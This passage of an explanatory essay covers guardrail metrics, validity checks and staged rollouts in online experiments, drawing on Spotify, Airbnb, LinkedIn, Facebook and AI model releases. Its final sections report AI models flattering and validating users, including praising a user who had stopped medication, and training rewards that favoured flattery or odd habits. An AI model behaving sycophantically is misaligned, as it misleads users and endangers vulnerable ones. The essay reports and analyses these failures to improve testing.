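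2. every guardrail metric has passed its non-inferiority test;
3. no success, guardrail or deterioration metric shows significant deterioration;
4. no quality test shows that the experiment itself is faulty.

The rule determines how to handle the errors from testing many metrics at once. The standard advice is to make each test stricter, which is right for the success metrics. If a useless change is tested on five independent success metrics, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, at least one will show an improvement 23% of the time. Spotify therefore divides the 5% among the success metrics, so it tests each of the five at the 1% level.

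The guardrails need no such correction, because a change has to pass all of them. Suppose a change really lowers one of five guardrails by the full margin. The test on that guardrail will mistakenly pass it at most 5% of the time, and the change must still pass the other four, so the risk of shipping it is at most 5%. Adding more guardrails can only reduce this risk.

But each added guardrail is another chance for a good change to fail. Take a change that really improves its one success metric and leaves five guardrails unharmed. If the six tests are independent and each has 80% power, the change passes all of them with a probability of

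0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

A team that plans every test to the industry standard will fail to ship about three out of four such changes. With ten guardrails, the chance that such a change passes all of them is about 11%, before counting any other requirement.

To prevent this, Schultzberg and his coauthors divide the acceptable risk of missing a good change among the tests. If β is that risk and G is the number of guardrails, each test needs a power of

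1 − β / (G + 1)

For a β of 20% and five guardrails, this is 1 − 0.20/6, or 96.7%. Each of the six tests now fails a good change 3.3% of the time, so the chance that at least one does is no more than their sum, 20%. The overall power is therefore at least 80%, even if the metrics are correlated, and about 82% if they are independent.

Raising power from 80% to 96.7% requires about twice as many users. The required number grows with the square of the distance between the assumed effect and zero, measured in standard errors. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, this distance is 1.645 + 0.842 at 80% power and 1.645 + 1.834 at 96.7% power, and the ratio of the squares is about 1.96. A team that can't get that many users can instead plan for effects and margins about 40% larger, which means tolerating more harm on every guardrail.

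To show how much the correction matters, Schultzberg and his coauthors simulated changes that improved five success metrics and left five guardrails unharmed, with two extra deterioration metrics and two quality tests. They repeated each setting 100,000 times. When all the metrics were independent, a team using the full rule with no correction would ship only 25.5% of these good changes. The share rose to 32.3% if the team corrected only for false positives, as most companies would, and to 85.9% with the proposed correction. When the success and guardrail metrics were almost perfectly correlated, the three shares were 61.8%, 75.6% and 95.2%. Real metrics probably fall between these two cases, so a company that ignores the correction may reject somewhat fewer good changes than the independent case suggests, but still many.

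The guide for Spotify's platform explains the correction differently, as a way to preserve the power to detect a worsening on each guardrail. This doesn't fit the paper's rule, because its non-inferiority tests already limit the risk of shipping a harmful change, however few users take part. The correction requires more users so that good changes can pass.

Deterioration tests have the opposite problem, because a single alarm is enough to stop the launch. If a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level on a harmless change, the chance of at least one false alarm is

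1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Adding users to the test would not lower the 5% rate of false alarms, so the team could still ship at most 36% of its harmless changes.

To limit false alarms, Spotify sets a total risk and divides it among all the deterioration and quality tests. With a total of 5% and 20 tests, each one runs at the 0.25% level, which makes real damage harder to detect. A true loss of three standard errors would trigger a test at the 5% level about 91% of the time, but a test at the 0.25% level only about 58% of the time. A company that tests many metrics for deterioration is therefore less likely to notice harm to any one of them, unless it also increases the number of users in the experiment.

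These drawbacks tempt teams to leave guardrails out. Schultzberg and his coauthors report that experimenters hesitate to include a metric if it would require too large a test. People often look at the metric anyway, and it influences their decision. The team then risks acting on a noisy number without having calculated how large that risk is. It would be better off naming the metric in advance and accepting a wide margin.

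Spotify treats the rule's output as a recommendation, even though the words "if and only if" suggest that the rule makes the decision. The company's guide says that when a guardrail metric gets worse, the team has "a decision to make", and Rydberg says that guardrails "don't automate the decision". He advises teams to ask how large the loss is, whether it will last, and whether the metric has a causal connection to what users value. The MSN test shows why these questions are sensible. But Rydberg also warns that a team that waits for the results before deciding what counts as a loss will explain every loss away. A team that can waive a guardrail after seeing the results runs the same risk, at least if it decides alone.

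It is hard to tell how often Spotify's guardrails stop a launch. Rydberg writes that the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after guardrail metrics detect a worsening, but later includes in that 42% changes that only failed to improve their target. Those changes would have failed without guardrails, so the share that guardrails stopped must be smaller, and the article does not give it. The article also promotes Spotify's testing platform, which is another reason to be careful with the figure.

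### Airbnb's guardrails and the people behind them

In a large company, the harm from a test often falls on a team other than the one running it. A fraud team may block more bad bookings but annoy honest guests, whose satisfaction is another team's goal. Airbnb built its Experiment Guardrails system for such cases. InfoQ's *Airbnb*, a news article that draws on an account by Airbnb data scientist Tatiana Xifara, describes three checks. If a change fails any of them, the affected teams and other stakeholders examine it.

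The impact guardrail flags a change if the metric's estimated percentage loss is larger than a threshold t, even if the estimate is not statistically significant.

The power guardrail requires the test to be large enough to make this estimate precise enough to use. Its standard error must be smaller than a set fraction of t, for example 0.8 × t. If t is 1%, the test has to continue until the standard error is below 0.8 percentage points.

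The significant-negative guardrail flags any statistically significant loss, however small. Airbnb can add it for especially sensitive metrics such as revenue, where even a tiny percentage loss can be a lot of money.

When the standard error is 0.8t, Airbnb's impact guardrail catches more harm than a deterioration test and lets more harmless changes through than a non-inferiority test. The guardrail flags a change at an estimated loss of t. A deterioration test at the 5% level would raise an alarm only if the estimated loss exceeded about 1.3t, and a non-inferiority test with a margin of t would block the launch unless the estimate showed a gain of at least 0.3t.

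With these numbers, the check flags a harmless change about 11% of the time, a true loss of t half the time, and a true loss of 2t about 89% of the time. If the company applied it to ten independent metrics, about two thirds of harmless changes would get at least one flag. An automatic veto at this threshold would therefore reject many good ideas, while a mistaken flag does less damage if it only starts a review.

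The threshold can also depend on coverage, the share of users in the test. A test with a quarter of the users has a standard error twice as large, so with a fixed t it would have to run much longer to satisfy the power guardrail. Airbnb can avoid this by allowing a larger t for tests with lower coverage. If t doubles when coverage falls to a quarter, both tests take about the same time. The larger t allows a greater loss per affected user, but if the change only ever reaches that quarter of users, a loss of 2t among them is a loss of only 0.5t across the whole company. The larger threshold is harder to justify if Airbnb plans to release the change to everybody later.

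According to InfoQ, the system flags about 25 experiments a month, and the company stops about 5 of them after review. Presumably the other 20 or so go ahead. Some of these were probably false alarms, and in others the stakeholders may have accepted a real loss in exchange for a larger gain. The figures don't separate the two, so we can't tell whether review mostly filters out false alarms, which would mean the system works well, or mostly gives the affected teams a chance to object to real losses, usually without success.

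Even then, the affected team learns of the harm before the launch, and the team that wants to launch has to defend the trade-off to somebody with different goals. Under Spotify's rule, a team that examines its own guardrail result might never have to do that.

Spotify manages shared parts of its product partly through mandatory guardrails. In 2025, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on its mobile app's home screen. The company sets the required guardrails for the whole screen, so no team can leave out a metric that matters to the others. Rydberg adds that every experiment on the platform must also monitor some global metrics, such as app stability. A company could easily combine these requirements, which prevent a team from omitting an inconvenient metric, with Airbnb's review, which prevents a team from deciding alone to dismiss the result.

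### Whose interests the guardrails protect

The statistics work the same way whether a guardrail tracks harm to users or harm to the company. In the examples so far, the two harms mostly coincide, since slow pages and crashes are bad for both. They may not have coincided in a case at Facebook.

*Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, *New York Times*, 2020) describes a series of Facebook experiments named "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook had asked users whether certain posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and users were more likely to answer "bad" for posts that many people had seen. Facebook trained an algorithm to predict which posts users would consider bad, and moved those posts lower in the news feed.

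In early tests, the new ranking reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company calls these visits sessions, and its executives monitor them closely. An internal summary that the *Times* reviewed called the results good "except that it led to a decrease in sessions", and said that this had motivated the team to try something else. The team then tested a version that demoted more posts, but less strongly. Facebook approved this version, which left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

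Sessions thus worked as a guardrail, whether or not Facebook used the word. The change did what it was meant to do, but sessions fell, and the company released a weaker change that did not reduce them. Roose and colleagues do not give the size of the fall or mention a margin, so we cannot tell whether the company was guarding against a serious loss or a trivial one.

Bing had adopted sessions per user because satisfied people return to a search engine. By that reasoning, the fall in sessions was a sign that the stronger ranking had made Facebook worse for its users. But the ranking demoted the kind of posts that users called bad for the world. Some people may have opened Facebook less because the feed had become duller, and others because it no longer provoked them. A count of sessions can't distinguish these reasons, and it would be just as hard to interpret if a chatbot lost visits after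 becoming less flattering, as it could.

Facebook disputed that usage decides such questions. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said that no change to the news feed "is ever solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the people who had talked to the *Times* had no decision-making authority. He also said that the company had a framework called "Better Decisions" for handling tensions between its goals. His statement about time spent doesn't contradict the internal summary, which is about sessions, and the word "solely" means that usage could still have been the deciding factor among several. Guy Rosen, the executive responsible for the platform's integrity, denied that Facebook had shelved two other projects because of politics or reduced usage, but his denial did not concern the ranking experiments.

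A leaked memo from April 2020 suggests this was not an isolated case. In it, according to CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation*, a researcher told colleagues that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, did not want to go ahead with parts of a proposal to reduce bad content in the news feed "if there was material tradeoff" with engagement. That condition amounts to a guardrail on engagement whose margin is defined only as "material". The memo is a second-hand account of his views, and Facebook has called the leaked documents a curated selection. The company told CBS News that the premise of the stories was false, and that it had invested $13 billion and had over 40,000 people working on safety.

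The company has also accepted large losses of engagement. In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Meta (2023), Facebook's parent company, points to a 2018 ranking change meant to show people more meaningful content. The change reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 50 million hours a day, and the company considered it a success. So a fall in engagement did not always block a launch. However, the change is a weaker example of putting users first than it appears, because CBS News reports that internal research found the new models were driving users towards misinformation and divisive content. Facebook replied that its ranking changes were not the source of the world's divisions.

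Meta also describes an Integrity Review, in which staff from different parts of the company evaluate many proposed changes before launch. A guardrail for users could stop a change that raises engagement at this stage. Senator Chris Coons had asked how the company resolves tensions between its main goal metrics and its integrity metrics, and who makes those decisions. Meta replied that its process aims to build the best app over the long term, and that safety and security are an important part of how it assesses the app, but it did not name a rule or a person who decides.

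## Validity checks, staged rollout and rollback

Guardrails only help if the test is sound and the harm appears before most users have the change. Companies therefore check a test for faults before they look at its results, and they release changes in steps so they can still reverse them.

### Checks that can void a test

Suppose the online shop again plans an even split, but its records show 42,000 visitors on the old page and 40,900 on the new one. The shares are 50.7% and 49.3%, which look close enough. To find out whether chance could plausibly produce this gap, the shop can use a chi-square test, which compares the observed counts (O) with the counts the plan predicts (E):

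χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Under the plan, each group should have had 41,450 visitors. Both counts are off by 550, so χ² = 2 × 550² / 41,450, or about 14.6. A properly working test would produce a value this large by chance only about once in 7,500 times. The test has a sample ratio mismatch, and the shop should not trust any of its metrics until it finds the cause. With 420 and 409 visitors, the shares would be the same, but χ² would be only 0.15, which is no reason for concern.

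A gap of this size matters because visitors rarely go missing at random. The new page might crash in an old browser before it can record the visit, in which case the 1,100 missing visitors bought nothing. If 4.10% of the recorded visitors bought something, the true rate for everyone sent to the new page would be 3.99%, and the gain over the old page's 3.70% would shrink from 0.40 to 0.29 percentage points. With the same visitors missing, an apparent relative improvement of 1% would really be a loss of 1.6%.

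Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes an MSN test that increased the number of rotating cards at the top of the page from 12 to 16. The team expected more engagement but measured less. The test also had a sample ratio mismatch, because some users had engaged with the new version so much that a filter misclassified them as bots and removed them from the analysis. After the team corrected this, the data showed a significant increase in engagement.

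About 6% of Microsoft's tests have a sample ratio mismatch, and the company hides a test's results until it passes the check. Its threshold is a p-value of 0.0005. Analytics Toolkit's *Does Your A/B Test Pass the Sample Ratio Mismatch Check?* is stricter and would usually discard a test at a p-value of 0.005. In 10,000 sound tests, that would mean about 50 false alarms, compared with 5 at Microsoft's threshold. Microsoft probably misses few real mismatches with its more lenient threshold, because it finds that they usually have much lower p-values.

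Some faults don't change how users are split between the treatment and control groups. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend regular A/A tests, which show both groups the same version. If more than about 5% of these tests find a significant difference at the 5% level, the testing system is faulty. An A/A test won't catch a fault that harms both groups equally. Microsoft describes a configuration error at Microsoft News that removed the search box for both the treatment and control groups. Comparing the two groups didn't reveal the damage, and the team discovered it only by comparing the treatment group with users outside the experiment.

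A chatbot developer can use all of these checks, but must be careful about which users it counts. If it analyses only users who rated an answer, and the new model leads more people to rate answers, the groups will no longer be comparable. The developer also has to keep the two versions separate. Microsoft warns that when both groups share parts of a machine-learned model, improvements leak from the treatment into the control and make the difference look smaller than it is.

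### The phases of a ramp

A ramp is a stepwise increase in the share of users who receive a change. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's attempt to standardize its ramps. LinkedIn ran over 5,000 experiments a year, and in 2015 its teams used more than 300 different sequences of steps. The average experiment went through four steps of about six days each, and teams waited about as long at 5% of users as at 50%.

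LinkedIn's answer was to give each phase its own purpose:

| Phase | Share of users with the change | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps | 1% to 25% | As short as the risk allows | Limit the harm from a bad change |
| Maximum power | Usually 50% | At least a week | Measure the effect precisely |
| Capacity check (optional) | For example 75% | A day or less | See whether the servers can handle the load |
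| Long-term holdback (optional) | For example 95% | Usually over a month | Learn whether the effect lasts |

The maximum-power phase usually has an even split because the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1 / (q(1 − q)), where q is the share of users with the change. This expression is 4 when q is 50% and about 21 when q is 5%. A test at 5% therefore needs more than five times as many total users for the same precision, which makes it a poor stage at which to wait for a significant result.

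For the early steps, Xu and colleagues define the risk of moving to a larger share as

R(q) = |δ| × r × q

Here δ is the relative change in a metric among the users the feature affects, and r is the share of users it affects. The people responsible for each metric decide how much risk to tolerate. Suppose a feature affects half of all users and lowers a metric by 2% among them. Moving to 10% of users carries a risk of 0.1%, and moving to 25% carries a risk of 0.25%. If the tolerance is 0.2%, the team can move to 10% but not 25%. LinkedIn also sets minimum values for r and q, so that a severe harm counts as risky even if it reaches very few people.

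The formula uses the absolute value of δ, so a sharp improvement raises the risk as much as a sharp decline does. This makes sense because a bug can also cause a sharp improvement, as when one raised Bing's revenue per user by more than 30%.

LinkedIn's software re-estimates the risk every day, using a statistical method that accounts for repeated looks at the data. The method allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that is too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. Xu and colleagues justify this imbalance on the grounds that LinkedIn can identify bad experiments quickly. If the data are still inconclusive after seven days, the software recommends expanding.

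Keeping a harmful change at a small share of users for a long time can lose more than testing it briefly at a larger share. Xu and colleagues consider a change that lowers revenue by 1%. Two weeks at 10% of users loses as much revenue as 1.4 days of a full release, and the test still can't detect the loss. Two days at 50% loses as much as one day of a full release and is enough to detect it.

Xu and colleagues replayed 484 past experiments to see what their rules would have done. The software would have taken 71% of them to the maximum-power phase in a median of 12 days, about half the actual time, and stopped the other 29%. The replay shows that the rules are faster, but it can't show whether they are safer because nobody established how many of the stopped changes were harmful. Xu and colleagues suspect that many were simply meant to move the metrics.

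A holdback group is a small group that keeps the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It can show whether an early effect fades or a slow one builds up. An early effect can fade quickly. When Microsoft News replaced the Outlook button on its home page with one for the Mail app, clicks on the button rose by 28%, then fell day by day. Microsoft attributed the rise to confused users clicking repeatedly. Xu and colleagues report that most of LinkedIn's long holdbacks ended without anyone learning anything, so they recommend them only to answer a definite question.

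For a chatbot, the early steps and the capacity check carry over easily. The week at maximum power is too short for the harm from bad advice to show. A holdback could run long enough, but the developer would have to keep the old model running and decide beforehand which slow harm to look for. The seven-day default is a worse fit, because the ramp will continue to 100% if no metric can detect a harm.

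### Automatic shutdown

Some faults are serious enough that a test should stop before a person notices them. Microsoft describes a Bing test in which a bug sent users to a "404" (page not found) error page, and the experimentation platform shut the test down automatically.

To avoid constant false alarms, Microsoft sets a range of acceptable movement for a metric and raises an alert only if the data show that the change lies outside it. A slowdown of two milliseconds may not trigger an alert even if it is statistically significant, while a 0.1% change in a key reliability metric might. One Bing configuration alerts the team to a statistically significant drop of 5% or more in a page's click rate. Microsoft ranks alerts by severity but has turned on automatic shutdown for only some experiments.

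Airbnb uses automatic shutdown more widely. *How Airbnb safeguards changes in production*, by Lin, Ramasamy and colleagues, describes Safe Deploys, which expands a new experiment in stages and monitors it in near real time for the first 24 hours. Safe Deploys stops the experiment if a metric has fallen by more than 20% with an adjusted p-value of 0.01 or less. After the first day, Airbnb switches to its slower, more complete analysis.

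The 20% threshold is high because the system has to produce a result within hours, and detecting a 1% fall would take about 400 times as many users. At that threshold, the system can miss a serious fault in one part of the product. A bug that blocks every booking in a browser used by 10% of guests would lower total bookings by only about 10%. Airbnb's system can also compute metrics for separate groups of users, which would reveal such a fault.

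Before Safe Deploys, nearly a quarter of Airbnb's teams expanded their experiments by hand and checked charts at each step. Significant declines were often hard to see in these charts. Lin and colleagues report that over 85% of experiments now start with the system and that it has helped prevent dozens of incidents. These are the company's own figures, and they don't include the number of harmless experiments the system stopped.

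### What fast alarms miss in a language model

Crashes, slow responses and sudden increases in refusals suit this kind of alarm because a developer can count them within minutes and knows which direction is bad. The content flags that led OpenAI to roll back a version of o4-mini in June 2025 were a similar signal. It is much harder to set an alarm for answers that have become slightly worse.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure faults made the company's Claude models worse in August and September of that year. Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. None of this revealed the problem in time, and the company began investigating in late August because users kept complaining.

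One fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers increased this share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing.

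On 25 August, a configuration error began putting occasional Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. The third fault was a bug in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the chips. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next word from consideration. An older workaround had accidentally hidden it until Anthropic removed the workaround in late August.

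The routing fault was hidden in averages over all traffic. Suppose the right servers give a bad answer to 10% of requests and the wrong servers to 30%. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate of bad answers rises only from 10% to 10.16%. By the formula from the checkout test, detecting this rise would take about 560,000 judged answers from before the fault began and as many from after. Comparing the two kinds of server would take about 60 answers from each, but only someone who already suspected the servers would make that comparison.

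Anthropic gives several other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so the benchmark scores barely reflected the faults. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed, and the company had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The character test is a good way to detect that problem quickly, but the company wrote it only after it knew what to look for.

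Something similar happened in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a new wave of complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to make it faster. It reversed this after nearly five weeks.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made this happen on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it had done things. The fix took 15 days.
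- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction four days later.

The company's evaluations showed that the first change slightly lowered intelligence and greatly reduced delay. It accepted that trade-off, which it now calls the wrong one. If it had set a margin for intelligence beforehand, it would at least have had to state how much loss was too much.

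The bug that erased Claude's reasoning got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend checking all pairs of overlapping experiments for such interactions. Many Anthropic employees also used a different version of Claude Code from the public, so their experience did not reliably reflect that of other users. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the 3% drop in performance appeared only when Anthropic ran broader evaluations.

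Anthropic now plans longer observation periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might make the model less capable. Before it made these plans, it had lost some users' trust. Fortune (2026) reported that several users said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses.

Complaints don't always have a single clear cause. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports on OpenAI's investigation of similar complaints about Codex, its programming tool. The team found a combination of smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour rather than one large fault. In such a case, it isn't obvious which release to roll back.

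A change in tone is even harder to catch. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins without any evaluation score collapsing. OpenAI looked into the habit after users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly familiar and a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1 launched. The main cause was a reward used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but two thirds of all goblin mentions.

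OpenAI could count mentions of goblins once somebody had thought to look for them. Sycophancy has no such keyword, and it may raise ratings and return visits instead of lowering them. An alarm like Airbnb's, which looks for steep falls, would miss such a rise. LinkedIn's formula would flag an improvement only if it were large, and somebody would still have to work out whether it was good news.

### Whether a release can be undone

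LinkedIn's tolerance for risky steps depends on its ability to reverse them. With a language model, even the technical part of a reversal can be slow. Anthropic had a fix for its routing fault on 4 September 2025, but the fix took until 16 September to reach all of Anthropic's own platform and until 18 September to reach Amazon's cloud service.

Training can also carry a fault into the next model. OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward that favoured goblins. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It had the same fault, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress it.

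The effects on users are harder to reverse than a software change. If a bug in the shop's checkout charges people twice, the shop can return the money. If a model encourages somebody to stop taking medication or leave a partner, restoring the previous model does nothing for that person. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 after users had already received advice from it.

Starting with a small group reduces the number of people harmed, but not the harm to each of them. If a chatbot has 100 million users, a 1% phase exposes a million people. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would reach about 100 of them, probably too few to show up in the metrics. The usual defence, that a full release would have harmed 10,000, is good if the developer has no particular reason to expect the harm, but weak if its own testers have already warned of it. Kohavi and Longbotham suggest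 asking whether the company's standards would allow it to ship the change to everyone without an experiment. If they wouldn't, limiting the change to 1% of users doesn't make it acceptable.

Users may also resist the reversal, because they can become much more attached to a model than to a checkout page. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model picker. Many users protested. Some preferred the older model's warmer style, and some had come to treat it as a companion. On 8 August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again, and it returned within days. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

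The episode supports the premise that developers can technically undo a release, since OpenAI still had the old model and quickly brought it back. But it also shows that withdrawing a model has its own risks, which probably grow the longer people have used it. OpenAI could have staged the withdrawal like any other change, removing GPT-4o for 1% of its users first. It would then have learned how strongly people objected before everyone lost the model, though not whether their attachment was good for them.

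## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released to everyone a GPT-4o update that users had liked in an A/B test, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. The public record of how this happened is unusually detailed, although OpenAI has never published the test's length, size or results.

### From training to rollback

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, but its early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

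Changes that look harmless when tested separately can have this effect together because training favours whichever kind of answer scores higher. As an invented example, suppose the combined signals score an honest answer 0.40 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.15. The honest answer still leads by 0.25 points with any one change and by 0.10 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and training starts to favour it.

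OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update with slightly different recipes. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the company ran an A/B test with some users on the handful of versions that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. According to four employees, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

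HH also had to go through a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI decided to launch it anyway.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. In its release notes, OpenAI mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". That Friday, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025), Altman agreed with a user on X who complained that the model had lately felt like a yes-man. Other users posted examples. When one jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites one of the more serious reports, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing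 radio signals through the walls, and the model praised them for speaking their truth.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", while the new one included instructions to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery. OpenAI later said the old wording wasn't the cause of the sycophancy, although it had looked like an obvious one. The new prompt was a stopgap. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out that instructions can't easily remove behavior that training has built into a model.

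On Monday 28 April, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which it had released in late March. The rollback took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version first, and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

### Two explanations of the launch decision

OpenAI mostly attributes the mistake to poor measurement. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it ran before deployment tracked sycophancy, and the A/B test lacked the right signals to reveal it. OpenAI also says that its expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users than to these impressions, which it now describes as the wrong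 call.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries treat that choice as more important. They report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update. Three employees told them that Model Behavior had created a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. If so, people at OpenAI had identified the fault by name before the launch.

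In both accounts, the metrics outweighed the experts' doubts. The accounts differ on how clear those doubts were, though perhaps less than it seems, since the team could have discussed sycophancy on Slack without recording it in the formal test. This difference affects the remedy. Adding a sycophancy evaluation could fix the problem if OpenAI merely lacked a measurement. But if OpenAI had a clear warning and went with the usage figures anyway, it could disregard a bad score on the new evaluation too, unless such a score automatically blocked the launch.

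Neither account is easy to verify. OpenAI published its account a week after the release, when it had reason to defend its reputation. The employees spoke to the *Times* months later, some of them anonymously, after families had begun to sue the company. Georgetown Law lists what OpenAI has not disclosed, including who authorized the release, how the update scored and what threshold it had to meet.

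There is some evidence that similar warnings had failed before. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a *Wall Street Journal* article by Schechner and colleagues reposted by Low (2025), reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the answers users preferred in side-by-side comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Some staff warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them for later updates because the model was so successful with users. One person who worked on it said that the rise in daily users was a "'wow' bump", much larger than a merely significant one. This describes GPT-4o in general rather than HH, but it makes the newspaper's version of the April decision more plausible.

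### What each check could do

In the vocabulary of A/B testing, OpenAI had success metrics and some guardrails, but no guardrail covered the fault that HH had.

| Check | Result for the update | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage in the A/B test | Positive | Success metrics |
| Safety evaluations, mostly of direct harm by malicious users | No reported failure | Could block the launch |
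| Evaluations of deception and invented facts | Not published | Mostly tracked over time |
| Offline evaluations of capability, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Helped to select candidates |
| Expert testers' vibe checks | "Slightly off" | No formal standing |
| Sycophancy evaluation | Not part of the launch process | None |

Some of these labels are inferences. OpenAI calls its safety evaluations "blocking" but says it used its evaluations of deception and invented facts more to track progress than to block a launch. It never calls the live metrics "success metrics", but it treated them that way by launching the update because of them.

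The vibe checks served as an informal guardrail, and the experts who ran them noticed something that the other checks had missed. But nobody had decided in advance what should happen if the experts had doubts, so OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against figures from live users. Experts can often tell that a model's manner is wrong without being able to say by how much, and in an open discussion a measured increase in daily use will usually outweigh a feeling that something is slightly off.

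### Ratings as both reward and test result

Thumbs ratings had helped train the update, so they were a poor check on it in the A/B test. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 60% of flattering answers and 50% of equally useful honest ones. If 20% of the old model's answers are flattering, its approval rate is 52%. If training on the ratings raises the flattering share to 60%, approval rises to 56%. An A/B test would correctly measure a four-percentage-point gain, even though the answers were no more useful.

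Developers of machine-learning systems usually guard against this circularity by testing on data they didn't use for training. The A/B test did this in a sense, since it collected new ratings. Developers can use new ratings to detect that a model has merely learned the quirks of the people who rated its training answers, but not to detect a bias that most users share. If most people like flattery, the users in the test will reward it just as the earlier raters did.

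The other live metrics were not independent enough to help. OpenAI had used side-by-side preferences to train GPT-4o, and people may come back more often to a model that flatters them. LM Arena, a public website that ranks models by the same kind of side-by-side comparison, shared the problem even though it was an outside benchmark. According to the article that Low reposted, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did far better there than the company expected but barely improved on its internal evaluations of science and reasoning.

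It isn't clear whether the thumbs ratings were a new training signal. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood OpenAI to mean that it was using them as an additional reward for the first time. But in its first statement, on 29 April, OpenAI described teaching its models with such ratings as a general practice. The company may have used them before in another form or with less weight.

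### What would have stopped the release

OpenAI has not published the data needed to determine whether different launch rules would have changed its decision, so any answer is partly inference, though some answers are better supported than others.

HH would probably have passed a non-inferiority rule on the metrics OpenAI recorded, because users in the test seem to have preferred it and returned to it more often. If the test was very small, HH might have failed for lack of data, but OpenAI would then have added users and most likely got a clearer favourable result. The average could also have hidden a minority who hated the update. If 2% of users came back 10% less often and everyone else came back 1% more often, the average would still rise by about 0.8%. A separate guardrail for heavy users might have detected this, but only if the people who complained online also used ChatGPT less.

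Testing each component separately would not have stopped the update either. This is the most certain of the answers, because OpenAI had already run such tests and says that each change looked beneficial. To find a harmful combination, it would have had to test combinations. Ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is too many to test, but OpenAI could have trained ten more versions that each left out one change. Even then, it would have needed a measure of sycophancy, because the version without the new reward based on thumbs ratings might well have looked worse on thumbs-up and return visits. That would have given OpenAI another reason to keep the reward.

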